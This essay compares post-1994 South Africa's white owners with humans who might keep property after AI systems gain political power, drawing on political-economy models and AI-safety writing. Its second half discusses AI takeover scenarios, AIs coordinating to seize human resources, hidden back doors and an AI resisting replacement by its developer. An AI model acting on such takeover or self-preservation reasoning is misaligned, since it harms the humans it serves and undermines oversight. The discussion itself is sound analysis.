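White South Africans lost control of the government in 1994 but kept most of the country's wealth, and there is little evidence that a secret bargain explains this. Political economists argue that, in general, rich people who lose control of the government still have money, skills and organisation, and now have more reason to use them. The new government may also find that it would raise less by seizing their wealth than by taxing it.

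### Spending more after losing the vote

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) turned the first half of this explanation into a mathematical model. They distinguish formal power, which constitutions and elections allocate, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. Groups build informal power by lobbying, paying bribes, taking over political parties or hiring armed men.

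In the model, a small elite and a large number of citizens compete for control every year. The winner chooses the economic rules for that year and the political system for the next. The main example is farm labour, where landowners want rules that hold wages down and workers want a free market.

Only the elite spends money on the contest, because its members have much more at stake. Suppose there are 100 workers for every landowner. If nothing is wasted, rules that take a dollar from each worker give each landowner 100 dollars. A landowner will pay a good deal to keep such rules, but no worker will pay much to save one dollar. Citizens do sometimes organise, but the model treats the strength of their protests as a matter of luck. The elite wins when

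φMθ ≥ ω + η

Here M is the number of people in the elite, θ is the amount each of them spends, and φ is the power that a unit of spending buys. ω is the strength of that year's protests, and η is the extra power that citizens get from democracy, so it drops out under a dictatorship.

Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in:

φ × f(x) × (ΔR + βΔV) = 1

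The prize, shown in brackets, consists of the extra income from favourable rules this year (ΔR) and the discounted value of starting next year in a dictatorship instead of a democracy (βΔV). The elite's advantage before the protests, x, is φMθ under a dictatorship and φMθ − η in a democracy. The term f(x) measures how likely a little more spending is to change who wins the contest.

If spending buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, everything in this condition except x is the same under both systems, so x must be the same too. Each member of the elite therefore spends η/(φM) more in a democracy, which exactly cancels the effect of the vote. For example, if the vote gives citizens 500 units of power, there are 1,000 landowners, and a unit of spending buys a unit of power, each landowner spends half a unit more. The elite then gets the rules it wants as often as before. Acemoglu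 and Robinson call this result "invariance".

Their main historical example is the American South. The Civil War ended slavery and gave black men the vote, but the plantations survived on cheap labour. Landowners made it hard for workers to leave, intimidated black voters and eventually took the vote away from most of them.

### When the vote does make a difference

Exact invariance depends on strong assumptions. If bribery or intimidation works less well in a democracy, or if each further unit of power takes more investment than the last, the elite still fights back but wins less often. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the prize is large enough to be worth fighting for. They illustrate the model with history but do not test it statistically.

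It predicts, oddly, that giving citizens a bigger advantage can make the elite more dominant, because its members will spend more to escape a democracy that costs them more. Beyond some point, the effect reverses. If the elite is certain to lose even if it spends a little, its members may give up and democracy may become permanent. Whether they give up can depend on what everyone expects.

Reformers can also change the political and economic rules together, so that a group has less to gain from controlling politics. In England after 1688, Parliament gained power over the king and trading monopolies lost their privileges. In the American South, freed slaves got the vote without a comparable economic reform.

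A second version of the model fits South Africa better. It assumes that overthrowing a democracy is harder than influencing its economic policy. Democracy can then last long while the elite usually gets the economic policies it wants. Under some assumptions, it gets them even more often than under a dictatorship. Citizens still prefer this "captured democracy" if it gives them public services they value. White South Africans made no serious attempt to restore minority rule after 1994, and black South Africans got grants, houses and clinics while most property stayed with its existing owners.

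The timing of business lobbying also fits the model. Oppenheimer's group began meeting Mandela's economic team two months before the election, and its members soon revived the South Africa Foundation. But owners lost on labour law, the subject of the model's main example, and public spending eventually grew. Informal power therefore only partly offset the vote in South Africa.

The model also has a fixed elite, whereas South Africa soon had a black elite alongside the white one. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in much of Africa new elites replaced the old ones after independence and continued their worst practices. They also acknowledge that explaining this would require a different model.

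### Constitutions written by the losing side

Informal power can fade as generals retire and old loyalties weaken. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) argues that outgoing rulers therefore try to write their advantages into law while they still can. They may draw electoral districts that favour their party, appoint senators, give the army a veto, grant themselves immunity or protect property. They often require a very large majority to change any of these arrangements.

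Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 percent, the new democracy began under a constitution written during the dictatorship. Allowing for lasting differences between countries, they find that governments in these democracies spent 1.78 percent of national income less than governments in democracies that wrote their own constitutions or returned to an earlier democratic one. Social spending was lower by 0.51 percent of national income, and taxes on incomes, profits and capital gains by 0.58 percent. These gaps are real but modest. Between the early 2000s and 2019, South Africa's public spending rose by about six times the gap in government spending, under a single constitution.

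The effect of a constitution is also hard to separate from the strength of the elite that wrote it, because an elite strong enough to dictate a constitution might have kept taxes low without one. The book's results hold up when Albertus and Menaldo account for the kind of dictatorship that came before. But their earlier article (Albertus and Menaldo 2013) found that democracies redistributed more only if the old elite was weak during the transition, for example because it faced a revolution. That suggests the balance of power matters at least as much as the constitution's clauses.

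New democracies annulled 26 of these 80 constitutions, most within five years of the transition. Others kept the text but removed its worst features. Chile, for example, abolished its appointed senators in 2005, fifteen years after General Pinochet gave up the presidency.

*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) finds that constitutions based on inclusive agreements among elites improve the liberal side of democracy in their early years. Albertus and Menaldo also find that elite-biased democracies do well on checks and balances, so the same negotiation can produce both strong courts and weak redistribution.

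South Africa is the book's opening example, but it doesn't fit the book's evidence well. Albertus and Menaldo write that the apartheid government was "largely in the driver's seat" during the transition, although it failed to get the permanent veto it wanted. The country isn't among their 122 cases, probably because they count a country as democratic only once power has passed from one party to another. They also count a constitution as democratic if it was passed after a country became democratic. South Africa's elected assembly passed one in 1996, so the country had an inherited constitution for less than three years at most. Daily Maverick, which applied the book to South Africa, conceded that the book's definition of elite-biased democracy "isn't precisely applicable".

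### Rich minorities under attack

Wealth does not always protect a rich minority from losing its property to a poor majority. Amy Chua, a law professor at Yale, collected cases in which this happened. She first made her argument in a law journal article, *Markets, Democracy, and Ethnicity* (Chua 1998), and later expanded it into a book, *World on Fire*. She argues that free markets often concentrate wealth in the hands of a "market-dominant minority", an ethnic group much richer than the people around it. Democracy then gives power to the poor majority, and politicians compete for its votes by stirring up resentment of the rich group. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Democracy, Markets, and Doomsaying*, quotes her as writing that this "routinely results in confiscation, instability, authoritarian backlash, and violence".

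Her best-known example is Indonesia, where the ethnic Chinese were 3 percent of the population and, by her figures, controlled 70 percent of the private sector. According to The American Prospect's review of the book, *World on Fire* (2003), such minorities used to buy protection from dictators like Suharto. When his rule collapsed in 1998, rioters looted and burned Chinese shops in Jakarta, and more than a thousand people died. She also cites white farmers in Zimbabwe. Times Higher Education's *A minority opinion on the returns of free trade and free votes* reports her view that in Kenya and the Philippines, the threatened minority struck back against majority rule.

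The Indonesian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the worst riots came in Suharto's last days in office, a year before the first free election. Later governments lifted his ban on public Chinese festivals. Chua's list is also very mixed. According to *The Ethnic Question in Law and Development*, it includes Lebanese traders in West Africa, Jews in post-Soviet Russia and the Kikuyu in Kenya, who had long been powerful in government as well as business.

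South Africa is also a problem for the theory. Chua counts its whites as a market-dominant minority, according to Penguin Random House's description of *World on Fire*. Yet more than thirty years after they lost political power, no elected government has confiscated their property on a large scale. Her cases are good evidence that wealth alone doesn't make a minority safe, but they don't explain why some minorities lose everything and others lose very little.

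### When seizing pays better than taxing

Part of the answer is what the majority stands to gain. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A minority owns assets that yield 10 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, which makes 105 next year worth 100 today, all the future income is worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200, today. If the majority taxes this income at 40 percent, it collects 4 a year, and all the future tax is worth 80 today.

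The majority could seize the assets instead. New managers may run them less well, so let s be the share of output that survives the seizure. Seizure would also frighten lenders and investors, and the damage to the wider economy would cost the majority 40. Seizing is then worth 200s − 40, which exceeds the 80 from taxing only if s is above 0.6. A majority that could keep up 70 percent of the output would gain by seizing, but one that could keep up only half would do better to tax.

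If half the assets can leave the country before the government acts, the majority gets only 100 − 40 = 60 from seizure even with perfect new managers, so seizure is never worthwhile. If none of the assets can leave and the majority can run them perfectly (s = 1), seizure is worth 200 minus the wider damage, and the owners are protected only if that damage is at least 120.

A higher tax rate also makes seizure less attractive, because the majority would give up more revenue by seizing. At 20 percent it collects 40 and gains from seizure once s exceeds 0.4. At 50 percent it collects 100, and s has to exceed 0.7. By this arithmetic, the wealth tax that South African business rejected in 1997 would have made its property slightly safer.

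The illustration treats the majority as a single person who wants money. But voters may want land back because the state took it from their grandparents, regardless of what it yields, and a politician can win an election by appealing to that feeling even if seizing the land now makes the country poorer. Chua's cases are mostly about this kind of politics.

### Five protections in South Africa

The arithmetic suggests that five things can protect owners: assets they can move abroad, skills that are hard to replace, the damage that seizing property would do to everyone's confidence, ownership shared with the new rulers, and enforcement by courts or foreign powers. South Africa had all five, but their strength varied widely between assets and over time.

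Mobile assets gave owners moderate protection in 1994, when exchange controls still kept most capital in the country. That protection became much stronger after the conglomerates moved to London, although their mines stayed in South Africa.

Whites have kept most of South Africa's farmland, which can't be moved abroad, so the mobility of wealth can't fully explain why they kept it. One reason may be that the majority had little to gain from taking the land. Farming produces only about 3 percent of national income, most voters live in towns, and the constitution required the state to compensate owners.

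White South Africans' scarce skills were probably their strongest protection in 1994. White officials ran the Treasury and the army, and white engineers and managers ran the mines and power stations. ANC exiles had also seen neighbouring Mozambique lose most of its managers and technicians when most of the Portuguese settlers left around independence in 1975. In the illustration, s would have been low.

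This protection has since weakened, because there are many more black officials, engineers, accountants and managers than in 1994.

The threat of wider economic damage was also strong in the early years, when the country was short of foreign currency, and it still worked in 2002, when ministers backed down over the mining charter. But it protects owners much better against seizure than against taxes. Taxes rose after 2000 without frightening investors much, so owners who warn that any redistribution will ruin the economy are overstating the danger.

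Shared ownership was weak in 1994 because very few black South Africans owned shares. Suppose the majority in the illustration already owns a quarter of the companies. Without a seizure, it gets 80 in tax and a quarter of the remaining 120, for a total of 110. Seizing the rest then pays only if s exceeds 0.75, up from 0.6. Black economic empowerment and the growth of pension funds moved South Africa toward shared ownership. Similarly, after ethnic riots, Malaysia's government set out from 1971 to raise the Malay majority's share of company ownership to 30 percent, and the country's Chinese businesses continued to grow.

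A leader's own shares can matter more than the public's. A minister with a large stake in a bank would bear much of the cost of seizing it but get only a tiny part of the public's gain. This is the strongest form of Moeletsi Mbeki's argument that business used empowerment deals to buy protection, because the shares give their owner a reason to oppose seizure even if no one has promised anything. Many of the early deals collapsed, so the effect in the 1990s was probably modest. The effect is stronger now, with a former mining investor as president. White farmers are more exposed than shareholders because few black politicians or voters own commercial farmland.

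Constitutional enforcement has been strong, and it can deter a government even when the outcome in court is uncertain. When s is 0.8, seizing the assets is worth 120, compared with 80 from taxing them. If there is an even chance that a court will return the assets and the government will go back to taxing them, but the wider damage of 40 happens either way, the expected value of seizing is half of 160 plus half of 80, minus 40. That equals 80, the same as taxing.

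South Africa's courts are independent, and the property clause is hard to change. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend it to allow expropriation without compensation, but won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed in the National Assembly. An ordinary law signed in January 2025 weakens the protection in some cases, such as abandoned land, by allowing compensation of zero if that is just and equitable.

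Foreign enforcement was much weaker. In 1994 no foreign power was prepared to defend white property, although lenders could withhold money. President Trump cut off American aid about two weeks after the 2025 law was signed, but he could not overturn it. During the talks, owners could also rely on an army under white command, but that protection faded as the new government took control of the army.

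All five protections depend on the government caring about the future. In the illustration, a government that expects to lose office in two years would collect only about 8 in tax before then, but it could hand out seized farms immediately.

Zimbabwe's white farmers kept most of their land for twenty years after majority rule began in 1980. For the first ten of those years, the constitution barred the state from taking farms without prompt and full payment. In February 2000, President Robert Mugabe lost a referendum, months before a difficult election. His supporters then began occupying white-owned farms, and the government later seized most of them, despite court rulings and the damage to the economy.

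## Could a human minority keep its resources after AI systems gain political power?

Suppose AI systems came to hold most political power, either by holding office or because human officials could no longer govern without them. Humans would then have little political power but still own a great deal, as white South Africans did after 1994. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether people in that position could keep what they own. None seems to have used South Africa as a test case, so the comparison is this report's own.

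White South Africans lost formal power but kept informal power, because they had scarce skills and could move some of their capital abroad. Humans might lose informal power first. AI systems could take over most work while people still had all the votes, and take over government later. By then, people might have no skills that anyone needed and nowhere to put their money beyond the reach of AI-run governments.

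### Why AI systems might leave human property alone

The economist Robin Hanson compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that retirees have few skills to offer, so they look for low prices and a place where nobody will rob them, and they needn't share the locals' values. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between very different people. Hanson doesn't explain why the robots would want the same law for everybody.

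Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compares humans to pensioners. By his figures, Americans with six-figure incomes pay about a fifth of their income to support old people. He argues that they do so because emigrating or breaking the law would be worse, and that AIs might pay taxes to support humans for the same reason. Humans would also start with the computers, factories and money, so an AI that dealt with them would grow faster than one that set up alone. But American pensioners can vote and most workers expect to grow old, whereas humans in this scenario would have no political power and AIs would never become old humans.

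In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Salib and Goldstein begin with the reasons humans and AIs have to fear each other. Today an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent, and a capable AI that foresaw this would gain by resisting. Each side does better to attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans might then give AIs computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and by fighting, both sides would risk losing many future deals.

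This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than people expect, because even an AI that is better at everything may save its time for its most valuable work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI cleans five times as fast as a person but could be doing research worth $1,000 an hour. It would gain by hiring a human cleaner, since each hour of human cleaning frees twelve minutes of research time worth $200. But if running another copy of the AI costs $5 an hour, an hour of human cleaning is worth only $1, so the human still has a job but can't live on the pay.

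*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) looks for restraints on an AI that is greedy, indifferent to people and too strong to punish. If people can flee to a rival AI, an AI that takes too much from them loses future income. A patient AI without rivals would take only part of what people produce each year, because ruining them would leave it less to take later. And no AI can steal goods that people haven't made yet, so it may have to pay in advance. All of these restraints depend on people producing something, so they would fail if people lived off property alone.

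In *The case for AI property rights* (last revised in January 2026), Guive Assadi gives a reason AIs might leave human property alone that doesn't depend on human labour. He notes that property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and that the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and stop investing. AIs with wages and property of their own, he argues, would have the same fear.

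In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview, Daniel Filan asked why productive AIs would see the expropriation of unproductive humans as a warning. Assadi answered that AIs become obsolete too. AIs outclassed by newer models would live off their savings, as the humans would, and wouldn't want a precedent for taking property from anyone who had stopped being useful. Even AIs that never became obsolete might leave humans' property alone, because the weaker AIs they employed might otherwise strike or demand higher pay.

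### Dilution instead of seizure

Humans could also lose their economic position without anyone taking anything from them. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this point in a 2024 essay about Europe's landed aristocrats. The aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, at a time when factories and railways needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor economic and political force, and in many countries this happened without a revolution.

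One reason, according to Millidge, is that most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, and owning land didn't help anyone pick the right factory. The aristocrats also couldn't buy a share of every firm, because many of the fastest-growing ones started small and funded their own expansion. Landlords knew what a farm could yield and charged rent accordingly, but they couldn't tell what a site was worth to a factory owner, so the factory owner kept the value above the rent. Even when aristocrats did invest, managers knew more about the business than shareholders did and made most of the decisions. AI managers would have a much bigger advantage over human shareholders.

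If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they hold half the economy after 69 rounds and a tenth after 230. Millidge thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value, so the original owners' share would actually fall much faster.

Owners whose share of the economy shrinks can still get richer. If the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share falls from 100 to 5 percent, humans end up five times as rich as before. White South Africans experienced a milder form of this dilution, losing much of their lead in wealth over black South Africans without any large-scale confiscation.

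*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this relative disempowerment and warns that it could become absolute. AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and a person whose income had risen fivefold would still be poorer if the cost of food and housing had risen tenfold. Companies might also stop making things for human customers once they were a tiny part of the market.

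"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed them. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Black South Africans used this kind of dependence against apartheid. The mines couldn't run without black workers, so their unions could bargain before their members could vote. People whose labour nobody needed would have neither the miners' leverage nor that of the white managers.

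Some economists are more hopeful about owners. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect computers and robots to become the bottleneck once AI can do all essential work. If the AI serves human interests, nearly all income would then go to the hardware's owners. Few people would benefit, and most would have little to protect, because ownership is concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares.

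Assadi agrees about the dilution. He told Filan that AIs will end up with most property almost regardless of what people do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. He and Millidge mainly disagree about the remedy. Millidge wants to prevent independent AIs from copying themselves, trading and earning their own living, while Assadi would give them legal rights to do business.

### Would AI systems protect only each other?

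Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that taking humans' property would frighten other AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the big decisions. They can't say how the arrangement would end, but they predict that the city's humans would soon have nearly all the power. AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

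Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. Humans can understand simple deals, and may not need to understand complicated ones. Amazon's methods are far more sophisticated than those of a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. In the interview, Filan noted that people keep eating pork even though they could worry that killing pigs sets a precedent for AIs to kill people one day. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about that precedent, and that animals don't respect each other's lives either.

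South Africa's own history supports Yudkowsky and Soares. For decades, white owners watched the state take land and homes from black people and did not conclude that their own property was at risk. Investors trusted the owners' courts, title deeds and stock exchange because everyone could see whom the law protected. AIs and humans would be at least as easy to tell apart, so AIs could take human property without making their own seem less secure.

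Assadi can reply that any AI may become obsolete, whereas no white owner was ever going to become black. A rule for taking resources from the useless would therefore threaten the AIs themselves, but a rule for taking them only from humans would not, so the argument depends on which rule AIs would adopt. Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would make them care more about the division between AIs and humans, and that mixed companies and governments would blur it. This is plausible, but AIs could also promise pensions to their own retired models and leave humans out.

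Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to coordinate in ways that humans can't. AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. If they could check each other's intentions, they wouldn't have to treat the robbery of humans as a warning that they could be robbed next. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He adds that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and that a less sophisticated party might not be able to inspect it. He may be right that AIs will keep having trouble trusting each other, but agreeing not to respect human property rights would take much less trust than merging or sharing power.

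Filan raised a separate danger, that one breach might set off others. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 percent, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other. But breaches don't always spread. South Africa's government saw Zimbabwe seize white-owned farms after 2000 and did not do the same.

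Assadi's historical cases are less comforting than he intends. He argues that conquerors seldom take everything, and prefers Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans to Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming, which needs less land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi considers this economically rational, though not necessarily just. He estimates that the tribes would have kept about a tenth of their land. He also accepts that British settlers in Tasmania took everything from a people with much simpler technology and no government to negotiate with.

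### How much time there would be

Assadi's argument applies only if there are many AIs and the transition is slow. A single system that pulled far ahead of everyone in a few days would have no partners to alarm. Whether that could happen depends partly on what economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. AI research speeds itself up if r is above 1, but the process dies out if r is below 1. Assadi gives about even odds that r has been above 1 in recent years. But the supply of chips and data was also growing in those years, and a sudden takeoff would have to happen without new supplies of either, so he puts the chance of one at 5 to 10 percent.

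He also points out that AI abilities are uneven. In early 2026, AI systems could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble booking a flight, so he expected AIs and humans to need each other for a long time. But AI systems can quickly get better at tasks they do badly, so human owners might have less time to adapt than owners in South Africa had. There, it took about twenty years for black officials to fill most senior civil service posts, and owners used those years to move companies abroad and bring in black shareholders.

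A slow transition helps much less against dilution. Millidge assumes gradual, peaceful change over decades or even centuries, and still concludes that the human share shrinks. Faster growth only shortens the time between rounds of investment.

### What an AI would pay for human cooperation

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats this as a bargaining problem. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would apart. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. A strong partner can make that outcome worse for the weak one than its position before they met, so bargaining doesn't guarantee mutualism.

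In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get the share x, and the AI's output is

κ(1 − x) if x ≥ x̄, or θκ(1 − x) if x < x̄

Here κ is what the AI can produce from a unit of resources, and x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get less than x̄, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction θ of its former level. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it is just as productive without them. x_h is the share humans need to live as well as they did before AI. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x_h is one fifth.

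Mohseni proves that if the AI cares nothing for humans, a division that benefits both sides exists if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Human cooperation provides the fraction 1 − θ of the AI's full output, so the AI will give up at most that fraction of the resources to get it. If x_h = 0.2 and x̄ is smaller, an AI that could produce 70 percent of its full output alone would give up as much as 30 percent of the resources, which is enough for humans. An AI that could produce 90 percent alone would give up at most 10 percent, leaving humans worse off than before AI. κ doesn't appear in the condition, so an AI that needs human cooperation is less of a threat than one that doesn't, even if it is more capable.

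Humans might also be able to do damage. If a breakdown in relations would reduce the AI's output by a fraction γ of its maximum, humans can regain their old standard of living only if x_h < 1 − θ + γ. Against the AI that can produce 90 percent alone, a threat to destroy 15 percent would be enough. But as the AI's output grows, the same sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of it, so γ shrinks over time unless humans become able to do more damage.

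Once θ is 1 and humans can't hurt the AI, only its concern for them protects them. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight α and its own goal a weight 1 − α. Then α must be at least

κx_h ÷ (κx_h + b_H)

where b_H is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x_h still at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required concern approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to what humans need. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false.

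Competition can also eliminate considerate AIs. Suppose AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and considerate ones leave 10 percent of theirs to humans. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 15 percent of the resources of those they catch, selfish AIs lose only 7.5 percent on average, so they spread faster than considerate ones.

Mohseni answers four general objections. In nature, very unequal partners can stay together, but only while the stronger one needs the weaker one or controls its breeding. America's horses and mules mostly disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Economic growth could make humans cheap to support, but an indifferent AI would still lose something by supporting them. An AI that could get everything it wanted elsewhere might leave people alone, and Mohseni agrees that people would then lose nothing, but he expects an AI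 with open-ended goals to compete with them for land and energy.

The last objection is that law could protect humans whatever the AI's goals were. Mohseni replies that once humans can't enforce the law, either another AI must enforce it, in which case that AI's concern for humans matters, or the first AI must be constrained from within, which is a form of alignment.

This reply is too quick, because in Assadi's scenario other AIs defend human property out of fear for their own and needn't care about humans. In Mohseni's terms, these AIs would add to γ, and the threat they pose would grow with the AI economy. Most of Mohseni's results leave out this possibility because they treat all AIs as a single party. But Assadi still has to show that AIs would feel threatened, unlike white property owners under apartheid.

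### The five protections without skills or an exit

White owners in South Africa had some protection because their assets were mobile, their skills were scarce, and they shared ownership with the new rulers. Seizure would also have done wider damage, and courts or foreign powers could enforce property rights. Anglo American could move its head office to London because Britain had its own government and courts. If AI systems governed everywhere, moving would protect human owners only if AI governments competed for their capital.

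Scarce skills would no longer protect human owners either. They would already have hired AI managers, and a government that seized a company could keep those managers and lose no output. In the earlier illustration, the government would then gain from seizure unless it caused at least 120 of damage elsewhere.

Fear of damaging the wider economy could still deter AIs from seizing human assets, and the deterrent would grow stronger as the human share of the economy shrank. Suppose human assets are still worth 200 but have become 1 percent of an economy worth 20,000. Seizing them instead of taxing them gains at most 120, and a scare that shrank the economy by 0.6 percent would cancel the gain. White farmers may have benefited from something similar, since farming is such a small part of South Africa's economy. This deterrent wouldn't protect land or power supplies that AIs badly wanted for themselves,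 and it only works if seizure would scare other AIs.

Shared ownership could protect humans without depending on their skills. Assadi's proposal resembles black economic empowerment, since it gives the future rulers a stake in the existing order. In the same illustration, with no loss of output and the original 40 of wider damage, seizing the rest stops being profitable once AIs own two thirds of the assets. This protection would therefore be strongest when humans owned little. Even then, an AI government could cancel only the shares owned by humans, so humans would be safer investing through funds that also held AIs' money.

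Enforcement worked in South Africa largely because the ANC, unlike Zimbabwe's government, obeyed the courts. Hanson hopes that AI judges would apply one law to everybody. That would protect humans very well, but humans couldn't force the judges to do it. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs with property would at least have something to lose from a fine, though someone would still have to collect it.

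Shared ownership and a common law would have to be in place while AIs still needed humans. A party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so Mohseni wants binding commitments made early. Niel Barnard, the intelligence chief, understood this and wanted to settle with the ANC quickly because his side's position was weakening. But the ANC needed white officials and engineers for years after it took office.

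Early leverage might not help most humans. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several groups, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Only people who controlled the whole supply of something the AI needs, such as advanced chips, could demand more.

### Terreblanche's complaint against humans

Human owners preparing for AI rule could copy much of South Africa's settlement. They would want a property clause, shares for influential AIs and no accounting for the AIs' past labour. Terreblanche condemned the South African terms that would reassure these owners, because those terms let whites keep the proceeds of seized land and unfree labour.

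Digital minds (AI systems or other software minds with interests of their own) might one day bring the same charge against humans. By then, much of human wealth could come from the work of AIs that were unpaid and had no right to refuse. When Filan asked Assadi what people would own in the future he envisions, Assadi said they could keep their land and companies, including those that make AI, and would lose only the AIs. He compared this to the abolition of slavery, after which the owners kept everything except the slaves. Terreblanche objected to a settlement like this, in which the workers went free but the wealth they had built stayed with its owners.

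The charge assumes that unpaid work can wrong an AI. Nobody knows whether it can, though there was never any such doubt about black miners. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights rests on human safety and doesn't require AIs to be conscious, and Mohseni makes no claim about their inner lives.

AIs would also lack the kind of land claim that Africans had, because Africans held land before settlers took it, while an AI has nothing before a company trains it at great expense. The company's spending doesn't settle who should get the AI's wages, since paying to raise children doesn't give parents ownership of their grown children's labour. But humans would have a counterclaim, because AIs learned much of what they know from text that people wrote, and most of those people weren't paid for this use.

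An AI trained to like its work also differs from a man whom poverty and the pass laws pushed into a mine. This difference may not help the humans' case, since an employer who can choose what his workers want has more power over them than any mining house had. It would be hard to say who was owed the money. A South African family can say which farm it lost and when, but a model that worked in 2026 might later exist in millions of copies or none. Its successors might have no better right to its wages than anyone else.

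The parallel with South Africa is weakest on poverty. Terreblanche spoke for people who stayed poor under majority rule, whereas AIs that governed and owned most of the economy wouldn't need human property. Humans with no useful skills would depend almost entirely on that property, while white South Africans could still earn high salaries after 1994. Terreblanche also held whites collectively responsible, but blaming humans collectively would include billions of people who had never owned a share in an AI company. His wealth tax would transfer better than collective guilt because it would apply only to large fortunes.

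Some writers would accept humans holding a smaller share of resources. A commenter replying to Millidge on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests that AIs may deserve control of the future as much as human children do, which would make a peaceful decline in the human share much less troubling. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* also favours sharing power with AIs, but doesn't count a transition as peaceful if they steal humanity's wealth. That standard still allows the human share to shrink through dilution.

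Humans could address part of the complaint in advance by paying AI systems that might have interests of their own. The AIs would then own part of the economy before they governed it, which by the arithmetic above would also make the remaining human property safer. South African businesses faced a similar choice when Terreblanche proposed a wealth tax, and they rejected the tax.
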